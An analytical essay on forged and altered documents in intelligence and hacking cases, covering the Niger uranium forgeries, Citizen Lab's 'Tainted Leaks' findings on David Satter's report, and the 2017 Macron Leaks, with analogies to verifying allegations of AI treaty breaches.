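Counting summaries of one document as independent reports can greatly distort a judgement. Suppose an analyst gives the uranium story a 10 per cent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that each new report is three times as likely to appear if the story is true as if it is false. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 27 and raise the probability to 75 per cent. If all three summarise one document, the odds should only triple, which raises the probability to 25 per cent.

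By early 2003 the American file seemed to contain support from many directions, but several of them led back to the same papers.

| Apparent support | What lay behind it |
|---|---|
| Three Italian reports to the CIA, 2001 to 2002 | The forged papers |
| The papers from Burba, October 2002 | The same papers, which naturally agreed with the reports |
| A French foreign ministry official, who told the State Department in November 2002 that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger | The same papers, as the US government learned on 4 March 2003 |
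| A former prime minister of Niger, interviewed in 2002 | A separate memory of an Iraqi approach in 1999 about "expanding commercial relations", which he took to mean uranium |
| A US Navy report of uranium stored for Iraq in Benin, November 2002 | A businessman's tip. No American official contacted him, and an officer who visited the warehouses saw only bales of cotton |

The French statement was probably the most misleading entry, since France knew Niger's mines well and was sceptical about the war. It looked like an informed opinion from a government with no reason to help the American case.

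American analysts noticed that the second Italian report matched intelligence from 1999 about al-Zahawie's travel plans, and this made the uranium deal seem more credible. The match should have made much less difference, since a forger who knew about the trip could have built the agreement around it.

Shared mistakes can reveal circular reporting. The impossible Wednesday appeared in both an Italian report and the letters. Two independent informants might both describe a true meeting, but they would be unlikely to give it the same wrong weekday, which suggests that one text came from the other. The CIA later concluded that all three Italian reports were based on the letters, and recalled the reports in April 2003.

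States judging an AI breach allegation could make the same mistake. If three allied services reported that a rival had hidden a training run, the adjudicator would need to know whether the reports came from separate sources or all summarized the same leaked memo.

### Why the doubts did not stop the claim

The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted the story from the start. Its analysts argued that a French-led consortium controlled the mines, that Niger would not risk its relations with aid donors, and that a shipment that large would be very hard to hide. In March 2002 the bureau circulated an assessment that a sale was unlikely. A former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, visited Niger for the CIA around the same time and came back believing there was nothing to the story. But he also reported that the former prime minister remembered the Iraqi approach. According to the Senate Intelligence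 Committee's *Niger Conclusions* (2004), most analysts thought his trip made the original reports more credible, while the State Department's analysts thought it supported their doubts.

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies wrote in a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes that Iraq was "vigorously trying to procure" uranium. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, calling the claims that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". While reformatting the text, staff accidentally moved the dissent to an annex on aluminium tubes, about 60 pages from the passage on uranium, and the bureau's analysts did not notice.

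The CIA contradicted itself. On 5 and 6 October it urged the White House to remove a line about African uranium from a speech by George W. Bush, saying that the evidence was weak and that one of the two mines was flooded. The CIA's director, George Tenet, also telephoned the White House, which removed the line. On 7 October, the day Bush gave the speech, the CIA suggested wording for a White House paper that again described Iraq as seeking uranium from Africa.

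When the letters arrived a few days later, a State Department analyst became suspicious almost at once. One of the accompanying papers bore an embassy stamp he called "funky" and described a military campaign against the major powers, coordinated by Niger's embassy in Rome and waged by a group of countries that included both Iraq and Iran. He found this completely implausible, and because the uranium papers had the same stamp, he suspected those too. He offered copies to colleagues, and the bureau handed them out at a meeting on 16 October. Nobody from the CIA remembered taking one, but investigators later found a set in a CIA vault, where someone had filed it without passing it on.

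Because of the Italian reports, CIA analysts believed they already had the text of the letters and did not ask for the originals, which contained the evidence of forgery. On 13 January 2003 the State Department analyst wrote to colleagues that the agreement was probably a hoax. The CIA then requested copies and received them on 16 January. Two of its analysts noticed inconsistencies but did not think the papers were obvious forgeries, so the CIA sent the papers for translation. The translators finished on 7 February, but their version no longer showed some of the signs of forgery.

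On 19 December the State Department published a fact sheet accusing Iraq of hiding its efforts to buy uranium from Niger. The department's intelligence bureau asked for the word "reported" to be added, but too late. In mid-January the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for evidence, other than the aluminium tubes, of an Iraqi nuclear programme. A CIA analyst later said he would not have listed uranium among the best evidence, but he lowered his standard when asked what else there was.

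On 28 January Bush told Congress that the British government had learned that Saddam Hussein "recently sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa". Officials had chosen to cite the British dossier because it was public and the American intelligence was secret. The CIA official who discussed the sentence with the White House objected to revealing sources but not to the claim. Tenet had received a draft but did not read it. Attributing the claim to the British gave it extra authority, although the CIA had told Congress in October that they had exaggerated.

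The *Niger Conclusions* blame the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency for not examining the papers carefully enough to see their "obvious problems". This explains January better than the previous autumn, when the CIA had doubts but applied them inconsistently. The uranium was also a side issue for most analysts, who had left it out of the main judgements of the October estimate. The aluminium tubes mattered far more to that estimate, so few analysts had a pressing reason to investigate the uranium. It became important mainly when politicians used it, because tubes and magnets had other uses, while Iraq had no use for uranium except a weapon.

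### The cost of keeping the papers from the inspectors

The IAEA had known since at least the autumn of 2002 that a dossier lay behind the Niger claims, but the United States refused to provide it until February 2003, according to IRmep. On 6 January 2003, after the State Department's fact sheet, Jacques Baute, head of the IAEA's Iraq office, asked for information about the deal. The United States handed over the papers one week after Bush's speech and 118 days after Burba had brought them to its embassy.

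The inspectors then took 27 days to report their finding. At that pace, they could have exposed the letters by about mid-November if the State Department had sent them on as soon as it received them, a month before the fact sheet and more than two months before the speech. Earlier exposure might not have prevented the war, which went ahead even after ElBaradei's statement, but officials would have found it much harder to repeat the allegation.

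Governments often withhold intelligence to protect an informant or an ally. That reason was weak here, since a journalist had carried the papers into an embassy and had other copies. When the Americans finally gave the papers to the IAEA, they warned that they could not confirm the reports and had questions about some of the claims. The warning was honest, but it also shows they had unresolved doubts about evidence their president had just relied on in public.

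Evidence that inspectors have not seen can also sustain a refuted claim. *Some Evidence on Iraq Called Fake* (Warrick, 2003) reported ElBaradei's finding in the Washington Post on 8 March. The same day, the Defense Intelligence Agency told the defence secretary that the IAEA was dismissing the claim largely because of one set of documents, and that the United States had other information it had not shared. That information consisted of the report on Wilson's trip, the Navy's tip about Benin and a fax found on a Somali businessman. The fax did not mention uranium, Iraq or Niger. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, the CIA accepted on 11 March that the letters were not authentic. In June it advised Tenet internally that the remaining reports were not enough to conclude that Iraq had sought uranium abroad. The inspectors could have helped the CIA reach that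 view before the war if they had seen those reports.

### Britain's separate evidence

Britain never withdrew its claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa. Its dossier of September 2002 mentioned only "Africa", and ministers first indicated that they meant Niger in June 2003, according to a written answer published by UK Parliament (2004). They did not claim that Iraq had bought any uranium, and they maintained that they had not relied on the forged letters.

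According to The Independent, Sir Richard Dearlove, the head of the intelligence service MI6, told a parliamentary committee that the information came from two sources, one of them based on documents. The Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002* (2016) reports that MI6 kept investigating after the IAEA questioned the documentary evidence but stood by its second source, and that the committee considered this reasonable. In July 2004, Lord Butler's official review of British intelligence called the evidence that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger credible and Bush's sentence well founded, a year after the CIA had stopped believing there was enough evidence for such a claim.

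Butler's review argued that the forgery could not undermine the British assessment because Britain did not have the forged papers when it made the assessment. This argument is poor by itself, because the CIA did not have the papers either when it accepted three reports based on them. Whether the forgery undermines the assessment depends on where Britain's sources got their information, and a government that has only a foreign service's summary may be unable to find that out.

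According to the Iraq Inquiry, the Foreign Office said in November 2003 that Britain had not shared the intelligence behind its uranium claim with the CIA. In September 2004 a minister, Baroness Symons, confirmed in a written answer (UK Parliament, 2004) that the intelligence had come from another state's intelligence service and that Britain had given the IAEA nothing. Ministers said they could not pass it on without the consent of the service that supplied it. That is a normal rule among intelligence allies, but it meant that the inspectors could not test the claim, which Britain still maintained after they found that the letters were forged.

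The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee concluded in July 2003 that the dossier should have reflected the uncertainty of the evidence. In *The Claim That Iraq Sought to Procure Uranium from Africa*, two MPs, Jones and Smith (2004), asked Butler's review to consider whether Britain was right to stand by the claim after the IAEA's statement. IRmep traces a British assessment of December 2000 to the forgeries but does not show the connection, and Butler's review linked that assessment to al-Zahawie's visit. Britain may have had evidence separate from the forgeries, including some about the Democratic Republic of Congo. The IAEA told the review that it had found no sign that Iraq had sought uranium since 1990, but could not prove that Iraq had never done so.

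### Who made the letters

Nobody has established publicly who wrote the letters. The Senate committee left that question to the FBI, so it traced the papers only from their arrival at the US embassy in Rome, according to Talking Points Memo. The FBI determined that someone had pasted invented text onto the stationery of Niger's government, which suggests access to genuine letters. Suspicion fell early on Niger's embassy in Rome. A source close to the UN investigation thought someone there had probably written the letters to make quick money, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Fake document tied to Niger Embassy* (2003). The Times of London later named alleged forgers, according to Truthdig's *‘Forgers’ of Niger Uranium Contract Named*.

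The FBI also thought, in June 2003, that whoever was responsible had acted for profit and without a foreign government. Its investigation had formally begun a week earlier. It closed the investigation in 2005, still holding that nobody had made the letters to influence American policy on Iraq. But files in IRmep's collection show that the inquiry had limits. The field office leading it did not know its full scope until September 2004, when it received the senator's letter that had prompted the inquiry. The FBI's laboratory had only photocopies to examine.

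Martino's wish for payment is also weak evidence of why the letters were forged, since the forger may have had a different motive. Burba told the FBI that she thought her source wanted money, but she could not rule out that someone had used him. Martino told an Italian newspaper in 2004 that he was the victim of "games much bigger than me", though he had an obvious interest in saying so. He also pointed out that the papers dated from 2000, before the attacks of September 2001 and well before the decision to invade Iraq, which makes it less likely that anyone forged them to justify that war. Someone may still have remembered the old forgeries later and recirculated them when they became useful, a possibility Martino raised himself.

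## Stolen files altered before release: the David Satter case, 2016 to 2017

The forgers in the Qatar and Niger cases made up whole documents, and investigators caught many of their mistakes by checking names and dates. Someone who steals a genuine document and changes a few lines has fewer details to get wrong. In October 2016 a pro-Russian website published an altered version of a stolen report by the American journalist David Satter. The changes made independent Russian journalists appear to be paid from abroad. Satter still had the original, and Citizen Lab's *Tainted Leaks* (2017) compares it with the published version and gives the clearest public account of how a stolen file becomes false evidence.

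### How hackers got the files

Satter was a well-known critic of the Russian government. He had investigated whether its security service was involved in the 1999 apartment bombings, which helped bring Vladimir Putin to power. Russia barred him from the country in 2013, officially for breaking visa rules.

On 5 October 2016 Satter received by email a fake Google security warning that someone had his password. Its "Change Password" button led through a real Google address to Tiny.cc, a service that shortens web links. A second email with the same story came on 7 October, and this time Satter clicked and typed his password into a fake Google login page. He had temporarily switched off a second login check that might have stopped the hackers. Shortly afterwards, Google recorded a login to his account from a server in Romania. The same server hosted the fake page, and Citizen Lab thinks it probably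 copied victims' emails automatically.

CyberBerkut, a self-described pro-Russian hacktivist group that appeared around 2014, published several of Satter's documents on 22 October, 15 days after the theft. The researchers found extensive changes in one document and no visible changes in the others. CyberBerkut had posted the altered document as screenshots, which don't carry the original file's metadata, so nobody could check the metadata for signs of editing. The researchers could not determine how the document got from Satter's inbox to the website, or who changed it.

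### Satter's report before and after

Satter had written the report for the National Endowment for Democracy, an American grant-making organisation. It described a Russian investigative reporting project at Radio Liberty, a US government-funded broadcaster. The altered version made the project look like a secret campaign across the Russian media.

| | Satter's original | CyberBerkut's version |
|---|---|---|
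| Scope | A project at Radio Liberty | A wider campaign, with references to Radio Liberty cut or changed |
| Articles listed | 14, all from Radio Liberty | 24, from a range of outlets |
| Subjects | History, economics and politics | Ten additions, mainly about corruption and wealth around Putin |
| Work by Alexei Navalny | None | Four of the ten additions |
| Translators | A note about one who worked for Radio Liberty | No note |
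| Risks to writers | A remark about working "without the protection of a full time job" | No remark |
| Period covered | The project's real dates | A longer period that fits the additions |

Almost all the added articles were real. One was about a fund that Putin's daughter managed, and another was about an expensive flat registered to his former bodyguard. A reader who looked up the titles and authors would have found most of them correct, but the claim that Satter's project had paid for the articles was false. The forgers had to remove the references to Radio Liberty because they would have made articles from other outlets look out of place.

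Navalny was a leading opposition figure whose Anti-Corruption Foundation investigated Russian officials, and the altered list made his work look foreign-funded. In its post, CyberBerkut presented Satter as an agent directing articles against the government. It said the United States was trying to start a "colour revolution", a term for the pro-democracy protests in former Soviet countries in the early 2000s. Russia's state news agency, RIA Novosti, repeated the story and cited "over 20" reports meant to discredit Putin and his circle. That number could only have come from the altered list, since Satter had listed 14. Other Russian-language outlets said Satter had commissioned the articles by Navalny's foundation.

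The story was harder to deny because an American-funded broadcaster really was running an investigative project about Russia. Satter would have had to admit this first, then persuade readers that the difference between 14 articles and 24 mattered.

Another addition, which is harder to explain, mentioned an article by the journalist Elena Vinogradova about Russian officials and businessmen. The newspaper Vedomosti was supposedly going to publish it on 24 or 25 October, a few days after CyberBerkut's post. Citizen Lab's summary says this strongly suggests advance knowledge of the article, perhaps from surveillance. But the researchers never found a published article that matched the description, and they accept that someone may have invented it or guessed wrongly. John Scott-Railton, one of the researchers, later gave a more cautious view that fits the evidence better. He said in Just Security's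 *Q & A With Citizen Lab on “Tainted Leaks” and Russia’s Disinformation Campaign* (2017) that the case suggested surveillance of Vinogradova but did not prove it.

### Two versions of the Open Society files

CyberBerkut had published altered documents before. In 2015 hackers stole files from the Open Society Foundations, a grant-making organisation run by the financier George Soros, and CyberBerkut posted some of them on 21 November. In August 2016 another website, DC Leaks, released a much larger set. It contained 2,576 files, according to *Soros, the Open Society Foundations, and the Continued Political Hacks* (Dissent, 2016). The set included some of the documents CyberBerkut had published, without CyberBerkut's changes.

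Elias Groll, a reporter at Foreign Policy, noticed the differences. He found both versions of at least three documents online, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *October surprise from Putin?* (2016). Citizen Lab confirmed his findings, found further changes and checked everything against originals from the foundations' IT staff. In all three documents, someone had inserted Navalny's foundation:

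- **A budget.** An extra row made his foundation look like a grant recipient. Whoever added it put a dollar amount in the column for the approval date.
- **A funding strategy.** His foundation appeared in a list of groups that would receive support. Further on, someone had added three Russian media outlets, changing "news site" to "news sites" but leaving the word "an" in front.
- **A paper on Russia's law on non-governmental organisations.** The new text described his foundation receiving money through Yandex, a Russian company with an online payment service.

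The two slips would have been weak evidence by themselves, because people make similar mistakes in genuine office documents. The second copy exposed the changes. It was also better evidence than a copy from the foundations alone, because DC Leaks was publishing the foundations' stolen files and had no reason to help them.

The Open Society Foundations help to fund Citizen Lab, which might raise doubts about the researchers' independence, but anyone could compare the two public versions without relying on either organisation. Satter's report was made public only once, so checking it for changes depends more on the copy he supplied. The National Endowment for Democracy should also have had a copy, since he had sent it the report.

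Scott-Railton told Just Security that both versions might have come out because of poor coordination or inattention, but that nobody could be sure. The foundations were lucky that DC Leaks included those files, because otherwise only the foundations themselves could have supplied the originals.

### The phishing campaign and Russian responsibility

The researchers were able to find other targets because Tiny.cc, the link shortener the hackers used, gave out its short codes in sequence, so links created at about the same time had neighbouring codes. The researchers tried about 4,000 codes near each of the two in Satter's emails and found 25 links to fake login pages, each made for a particular person. They repeated the search around a link sent in June 2016 to Aric Toler, a journalist at the investigative website Bellingcat, and found 198 more. The web addresses contained the targets' email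 addresses in a simply encoded form.

The 223 links were aimed at 218 targets. Citizen Lab identified about 85 per cent of the targets and found ties to at least 39 countries. The targets included a former Russian prime minister, ambassadors, military officers and oil executives. About a fifth were journalists, activists, academics and others outside government and business. The full campaign was probably larger. Trying every possible link code at one per second would have taken about 66 years, so the researchers could search only for codes close to those they already knew. They did not establish how many of the 218 targets were deceived or lost files, and they documented alterations only in the files of Satter and the Open Society Foundations.

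Much of the evidence pointed to Russia. A Bellingcat contributor had received a similar email from the address that sent Satter's first one, with a link to the same Romanian server. The security company ThreatConnect attributed attacks on Bellingcat to Fancy Bear, also called APT28, a hacking group widely believed to work for the Russian government. The fake login links also encoded their targets' details in the same way as links sent to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign in March 2016. The hackers seem to have tested one link on a Gmail account previously used to register a domain connected with APT28. The targets all worked on matters that interested the Russian government, or were close to people who did.

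The researchers called this strong circumstantial evidence of Russian government sponsorship, but not conclusive. Russian agencies sometimes use criminal groups, and several groups can attack the same person without coordinating. Most of the technical evidence also concerned the phishing, so it could help identify who stole Satter's emails, but not necessarily who edited the report.

In July 2018 a US indictment alleged that officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, had registered DCLeaks.com, according to the US Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts 12 Russian Intelligence Officers*. That October, the UK government's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks* listed "Cyber Berkut" among names associated with the GRU. If both governments are right, the GRU was behind both the altered Open Society documents and the unaltered copies, released nine months later, that exposed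 the changes.

The British announcement gave no evidence for the link to CyberBerkut and did not mention Satter or the Open Society Foundations. Ron Deibert, Citizen Lab's director, had already complained to Just Security that the public has almost no independent way to check what intelligence agencies conclude about cyber attacks. As in the Qatar case, though, nobody had to identify the forger to reject the document, because Satter's original showed that the ten articles did not belong in his report.

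### Why a few changed lines are hard to catch

In September 2016, the security expert Bruce Schneier warned in *Organizational Doxing and Disinformation* that hackers would start changing documents before releasing them. Forging thousands of documents is difficult, he wrote, but slipping one forgery into a real collection is much easier. He was surprised that nobody had seen this happen, although Foreign Policy had described the Open Society alterations a few weeks earlier. Schneier (2017) wrote in *Tainted Leaks* in May that Citizen Lab had documented the threat, which had until then been theoretical.

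Random spot checks are a poor defence against tampering. Suppose a leak contains 1,000 files and someone has altered three. If a newspaper picks 50 at random and asks the people who wrote them whether they are genuine, there is an 86 per cent chance that the sample will contain none of the altered files, and the newspaper may then trust the whole collection. It would do better to check the few files that support the accusation, but their owners may be the least willing to discuss them.

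The same problem arises within a single document. Satter had written much of the altered report, so an expert comparing its style with his other work might well have concluded that he wrote it. A newspaper archive would have confirmed that most of the added articles existed. To prove the alteration, investigators needed a record of what Satter had sent.

Finding a record to compare with leaked files takes time. Citizen Lab published its comparison seven months after CyberBerkut's post, and RIA Novosti had already reported on the files by then. Victims can warn the public sooner, as Emmanuel Macron's campaign did in 2017, but a warning does not prove which files are false.

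Some hacking victims warn that their stolen files may be altered before any are released. In May 2025 hackers posing as a US State Department official approached Keir Giles, a British expert on the Russian military, and over several weeks persuaded him to create and send them special passwords that bypassed the second login check on his email accounts. Google attributed the attack to a group backed by the Russian state. Giles then said publicly that he expected someone to manipulate the stolen material and release parts of it. Scott-Railton, Brown and Marczak (2025) considered this likely in *Same Sea, New Phish*, given the attackers' identity and record.

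An early warning of tampering is more credible than a denial that follows an embarrassing leak, because the victim doesn't yet know what the hackers will publish. But a warning is easy to issue, so a hacked company with something to hide could issue one too. It also doesn't help an adjudicator tell the altered lines from the real ones.

### What the victim has to reveal

Citizen Lab could make its comparisons because Satter and the Open Society Foundations gave it private files. Other victims may be legally unable to do this, or may not want to publish more of what the hackers stole. A forger can make a rebuttal harder by choosing a sensitive document to alter.

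In September 2016, hackers calling themselves the Fancy Bears' Hack Team released athletes' medical files from the World Anti-Doping Agency, which sets drug-testing rules for international sport. According to SecurityWeek, the agency said on 5 October that not all the released data matched its own database. The agency could not publish the correct entries without exposing more of the athletes' medical information.

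American prosecutors later accused GRU officers of the hack and said that some of the anti-doping agency's documents had been modified before release. The leaks contained private information about some 250 athletes, and the hackers contacted about 186 reporters to publicise them, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking*. The alleged hackers worked for Russia, whose state-sponsored doping programme the agency had recently exposed in a report. An AI inspectorate would also hold confidential files from the companies it inspected, and a state accused of a breach would have a similar motive to steal and alter them.

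A tainted leak may accuse someone who doesn't have the original documents. Navalny could deny taking foreign money, but the originals belonged to Satter and the Open Society Foundations. An AI company could be in the same position if someone altered a chip supplier's stolen invoices to show a secret purchase. The company would need the supplier to open its files, and the supplier might refuse in order to protect its other customers.

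A company whose own files leak has the originals, but it may have reason not to show them. If someone raised the computing figure in a stolen training log above an agreed limit, the company could produce the real log, but this might also reveal the model's size and training methods to competitors. If the company blacked out everything except the disputed figure, the adjudicator would have little context for judging whether the page was genuine. The company could also have edited the log before producing it, and there may be no outside recipient with a copy to compare. A guilty company could cite the same secrecy concerns as an innocent one, so the adjudicator would learn little from a refusal to open the files.

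## The Macron Leaks of 2017

On 5 May 2017, two days before the final round of the French presidential election, someone published about nine gigabytes of files stolen from people who worked for or supported Emmanuel Macron. Macron's campaign said the release mixed forged documents with real ones. Thousands of the stolen emails were certainly genuine. Two forged papers about a secret bank account had already appeared online that week, but nobody seems to have publicly compared the leaked files with the originals, as Citizen Lab did for David Satter's report. The campaign had also planted false documents for the hackers to steal, so a fake file in the release could have come from the hackers or from the campaign itself.

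### How the hackers got in

Macron's team said that phishing emails began to arrive in December 2016. *The “Macron Leaks” Operation* (Jeangène Vilmer, 2019) gives the most detailed account. The attackers knew that the campaign used Microsoft's email and cloud storage, and in March and April 2017 someone registered four web addresses that resembled those of Microsoft's login pages. One message offering advice on guarding against cyberattacks seemed to come from Mounir Mahjoubi, who ran the digital campaign, but the sender's address left a letter out of his surname.

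The hackers got into the accounts of at least five people: a speechwriter, the campaign treasurer, two members of parliament and the co-founder of a youth group. The stolen emails, none of which came from Macron's own account, run from March 2009 to 24 April 2017, the day after the first round of voting.

In the months before Macron's campaign asked the public to trust its word about forgeries, it exaggerated routine attacks and denied a successful one. In February 2017 Richard Ferrand, the secretary-general of Macron's movement, En Marche, wrote in Le Monde that its website and other systems suffered thousands of attacks a month, and he accused Russia of trying to destabilise the election. In *Oups, vos élections ont été piratées ! Vraiment ?*, the Le Monde reporter Untersinger (2017) found that most of these were the routine probes any public website receives. Even after visiting the headquarters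 and talking at length with the technical staff, he thought Ferrand's article was mainly a publicity exercise. According to *Macron's False Documents* (2017), a post on the American national security blog emptywheel, Mahjoubi later said that the Russian hackers had definitely failed, though he may not yet have known that they had succeeded.

### The offshore papers of 3 May

At 7 pm on Wednesday 3 May, two hours before Macron debated his far-right opponent Marine Le Pen on television, an anonymous user posted two documents on the message board 4chan. They suggested that Macron had a company in Nevis and a secret bank account in the Cayman Islands. American far-right accounts spread them on Twitter, and shortly before 11 pm Le Pen said on air that she hoped nobody would discover that Macron had an account in the Bahamas. Macron had predicted such a rumour on television more than two weeks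 earlier.

Journalists and researchers quickly showed that the papers were fabricated. *The Macron leak that wasn’t*, an analysis from the European Council on Foreign Relations, calls them bad Photoshop forgeries and mentions a video showing how someone could make one. Bivol, a Bulgarian investigative website, however, concluded that the forgers had access to the equipment of a large company or institution, because the files' metadata named two professional Canon scanners, one costing almost $30,000 and the other over $100,000. But anyone can type the name of an expensive scanner into a file's metadata in a few minutes. Bivol added that faked metadata would also be a sign of professionals, but by that reasoning no metadata could have pointed to an amateur.

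The user had a Latvian internet address but denied being in Latvia and boasted of hiding behind several servers, according to the BBC's *Macron Leaks*. Le Monde later found signs that members of English-speaking neo-Nazi circles had probably published the papers.

Jeangène Vilmer thinks the same people were responsible for the release two days later, because the user had promised more material. Jack Posobiec, an American pro-Trump activist, also told the BBC that this user had alerted him to a bigger story. The link is plausible but unproven. The user had promised records of bank transfers, and the release consisted mostly of email.

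### The release of 5 May

The stolen files first appeared on Archive.org, an online library, at a time that nobody can now establish. The rest of the evening is well documented, mainly by Jeangène Vilmer:

| Time in France | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:37 pm | William Craddick, founder of the website Disobedient Media, tells his Twitter followers to expect a major leak |
| 7:59 pm | Links to the files appear on Pastebin, a text-sharing site |
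| 8:35 pm | Someone posts the links on 4chan |
| 8:49 pm | Posobiec tweets about the files with the hashtag #MacronLeaks |
| 9:31 pm | WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, draws its much larger audience to them |
| 11:40 pm | Florian Philippot, vice-president of Le Pen's National Front, joins in |
| 11:56 pm | Macron's campaign issues a statement |
| Midnight | A legal silence begins and lasts until the polls close at 8 pm on Sunday |

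Craddick evidently knew about the release beforehand. Jeangène Vilmer thinks Craddick or an associate probably made the 4chan post as well, but that would not explain who stole the files. The person who posted them said that someone else had supplied them that day.

The hashtag #MacronLeaks appeared in 47,000 tweets in three and a half hours, according to *Hashtag Campaign* by DFRLab, a research group that tracks online disinformation. Automated accounts helped it reach almost half a million tweets in a day. These counts don't show how many people believed the leak. DFRLab's *#MacronLeaks Campaign Hits Resistance* (2017) reported that by Saturday morning several of the most popular tweets were attacking the leak.

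### What the archive contained

| Part of the release | Contents |
|---|---|
| Four mailboxes | Emails of the speechwriter, the treasurer and the two members of parliament |
| A cloud storage account | The youth group leader's files, with little about the campaign |
| Spreadsheets | The treasurer's campaign accounts (22 files according to ECFR, 32 according to Jeangène Vilmer) |
| A folder named "Macron_201705" | Papers from 2002 about Gemplus, a maker of SIM cards, and three recent files about a bank transfer and an insurance policy |

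The three recent files in the last folder were the only ones in the release that directly concerned Macron, according to ECFR, and they showed nothing improper. The Gemplus papers had nothing to do with him, since he was a student in 2002. But the folder's name falsely suggested new material about him from May 2017, which was enough to mislead readers without any change to the papers themselves. Some of the old papers concerned Ziad Takieddine, a Lebanese-French businessman. One Twitter user cited them to ask whether Macron was arming Islamic State, and nearly 2,000 people shared the tweet.

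### What the figure of 21,075 counts

Many accounts of the leak, including Jeangène Vilmer's, say it contained 21,075 emails. The number comes from WikiLeaks, which put a searchable copy of the archive online on 31 July 2017 and announced "21,075 unique verified emails", as Fortune (2017) reported. The whole archive contained 71,848 emails with 26,506 attachments, according to IBTimes UK (2017), so WikiLeaks had verified about 29 per cent of the emails.

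It did so by checking their DKIM signatures, cryptographic stamps that mail servers add to emails so that later changes can be detected. Raphael Satter reported for the Associated Press, in *WikiLeaks issues leaked Macron campaign emails to its site*, that WikiLeaks included the other 50,000 or so "for context". WikiLeaks also said a statistical sample indicated that the overwhelming majority of these were authentic. That may well be true, but if only one in a thousand were forged, the archive would contain about 50 fake emails.

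Robert Graham, an American security expert, had started checking signatures on the night of the release. In Errata Security's *Some notes on #MacronLeak* (2017), he described a validly signed Uber receipt showing one staff member's route on the night of the first round. Matt Tait, another security expert, explained in Lawfare's *The Macron Leaks* (2017) that the signatures on Uber receipts proved some emails were unaltered, helped identify the hackers' victims and ruled out the whole archive being fake. Neither the hackers nor the campaign could have changed a signed receipt without invalidating its signature.

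However, a forger would have little reason to fake something as mundane as a taxi receipt, and Graham warned that an email containing a scandal would probably have no signature, since most emails had none. As an example, he cited unsigned emails that seemed to show a parliamentary assistant buying drugs with bitcoin and having them delivered to parliament. The parcel's tracking number looked real, and a bitcoin payment matched the address, time and amount in the emails. But bitcoin payments are public, so a forger could have found a real one and written emails to fit it, much as the Niger forger could have built a uranium deal around a real trip. A reader of Graham's post also pointed out that one email seemed to date the order to 14 March, three weeks after the payment. Graham concluded that nothing proved the emails true or false.

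### Whether the archive contained forgeries

According to Jeangène Vilmer, the hackers found nothing incriminating and so altered some of the files. His examples include a reminder to buy "c.", supposedly cocaine, for the boss, and one suggesting that Macron was on a gay underwear brand's mailing list. He considers some of the emails too exaggerated to be believable. That is a reason for suspicion, but he does not produce an original or any technical sign of editing, and people also write foolish things in real emails.

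Other assessments conflict. The French journalist Antton Rouget estimated, after a year of investigation, that about 80 per cent of the release was genuine, but his estimate does not identify any forged file. ECFR's analysis found that the mailboxes looked real and untampered at first glance. WikiLeaks said during the election weekend that it had not yet found any fakes and was "very skeptical" that the campaign had worked faster than it had, according to IBTimes UK's *'Guilt by volume'* (2017). That doubt was reasonable, since the campaign issued its statement less than four hours after the links appeared on Pastebin. Nobody could have checked 71,848 emails in that time, although the campaign could have recognised its own decoys.

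The forgeries that researchers publicly proved were therefore the offshore papers, which circulated alongside the main archive but were not part of it. People soon confused the two. On the first night, DFRLab found posts using the hashtag to direct users to the archive as supposed evidence of offshore accounts. The Media Manipulation Casebook's *#MacronLeaks*, an academic case study, still describes the offshore papers and the nine-gigabyte archive as a single release posted on 3 May. A forger may not need to insert a false document into a stolen archive if readers will later remember it as part of one.

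### Nine spreadsheets and a Russian name

Someone had removed the metadata from most of the files before releasing them, but had failed to remove it fully from nine spreadsheets. Tait found that these still recorded an edit on 27 March 2017 by a user named Georgiy Petrovich Roshka, working in a Russian version of Excel.

This is poor evidence that anyone falsified the accounts. Excel can record a new editor when somebody just opens a file and saves it again, and Tait could not tell what had changed or whether any change was deliberate. The campaign could have checked by comparing the nine spreadsheets with the treasurer's own copies, but no comparison seems to be public.

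The name is better evidence about the hackers, though they may have meant people to find it. Matt Suiche, a security researcher, said it was impossible to tell whether the hackers had left it by mistake or on purpose. Graham told Wired that if he had been the hacker, he would have put such a clue in the files.

Suppose that, before looking at the metadata, an investigator thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that Russian hackers stole the files, a 5 per cent chance that hackers trying to frame Russia did, and a 25 per cent chance that someone else did. Suppose also that Russian hackers leave a Russian name behind in one operation in ten, that hackers framing Russia plant one in half of theirs, and that other hackers never do. Finding a Russian name then rules out the other hackers, but it raises the probability that Russians did it only from 70 to 74 per cent, while the probability of a frame-up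 rises from 5 to 26 per cent.

A clue is stronger evidence if an impostor would have struggled to come up with it. Reporters first linked Roshka to Evrika, a technology company in St Petersburg whose clients include Russia's security service. In October 2017 The Insider, an independent Russian news outlet, reported that he had registered for a conference the year before as a specialist from military unit 26165, which belongs to the GRU. A rival intelligence service might have known Roshka's name and planted it, but a prankster probably would not have known it.

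### The campaign's decoys

Mahjoubi said that the campaign could not keep the hackers out, so it tried to slow them down. Staff answered phishing attempts with false information, and he told the New York Times that they had also created false accounts full of false documents, so the hackers would have to work out which accounts were real. He said the campaign was happy even if this delayed them by only one minute.

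According to emptywheel, which quotes the interview at length, he would not describe the decoys or say whether any were in the release. Yet in the same interview he said the release contained false emails created by the campaign, along with authentic documents, the hackers' forgeries and papers stolen from companies. He had also told French radio that the leak included material the campaign had sent to the phishers.

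At least one leaked email looks like a decoy. It describes a plan to scrap Airbus military aircraft and buy Boeing ones, and it is copied to the CIA's "Bill Trumendous", a character in a French spy comedy. Two other names in the email come from a French comedy duo. Jeangène Vilmer concludes that Macron's team wrote it as a joke. This is likely, although a French prankster who handled the files later could also have written it.

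In *The Macron Leaks*, Boris Toucas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, gives the campaign's claims much of the credit for defeating the leak. He writes that they cast doubt on the whole collection within hours. This is convincing, because any scandalous email could have been a decoy and nobody had time to check. He also writes that the talk of decoys forced WikiLeaks to distance itself from the leak, but WikiLeaks had been cautious from the start. In one of its first tweets, apparently sent before the campaign had issued any statement, it said that the archive might be "a 4chan practical joke".

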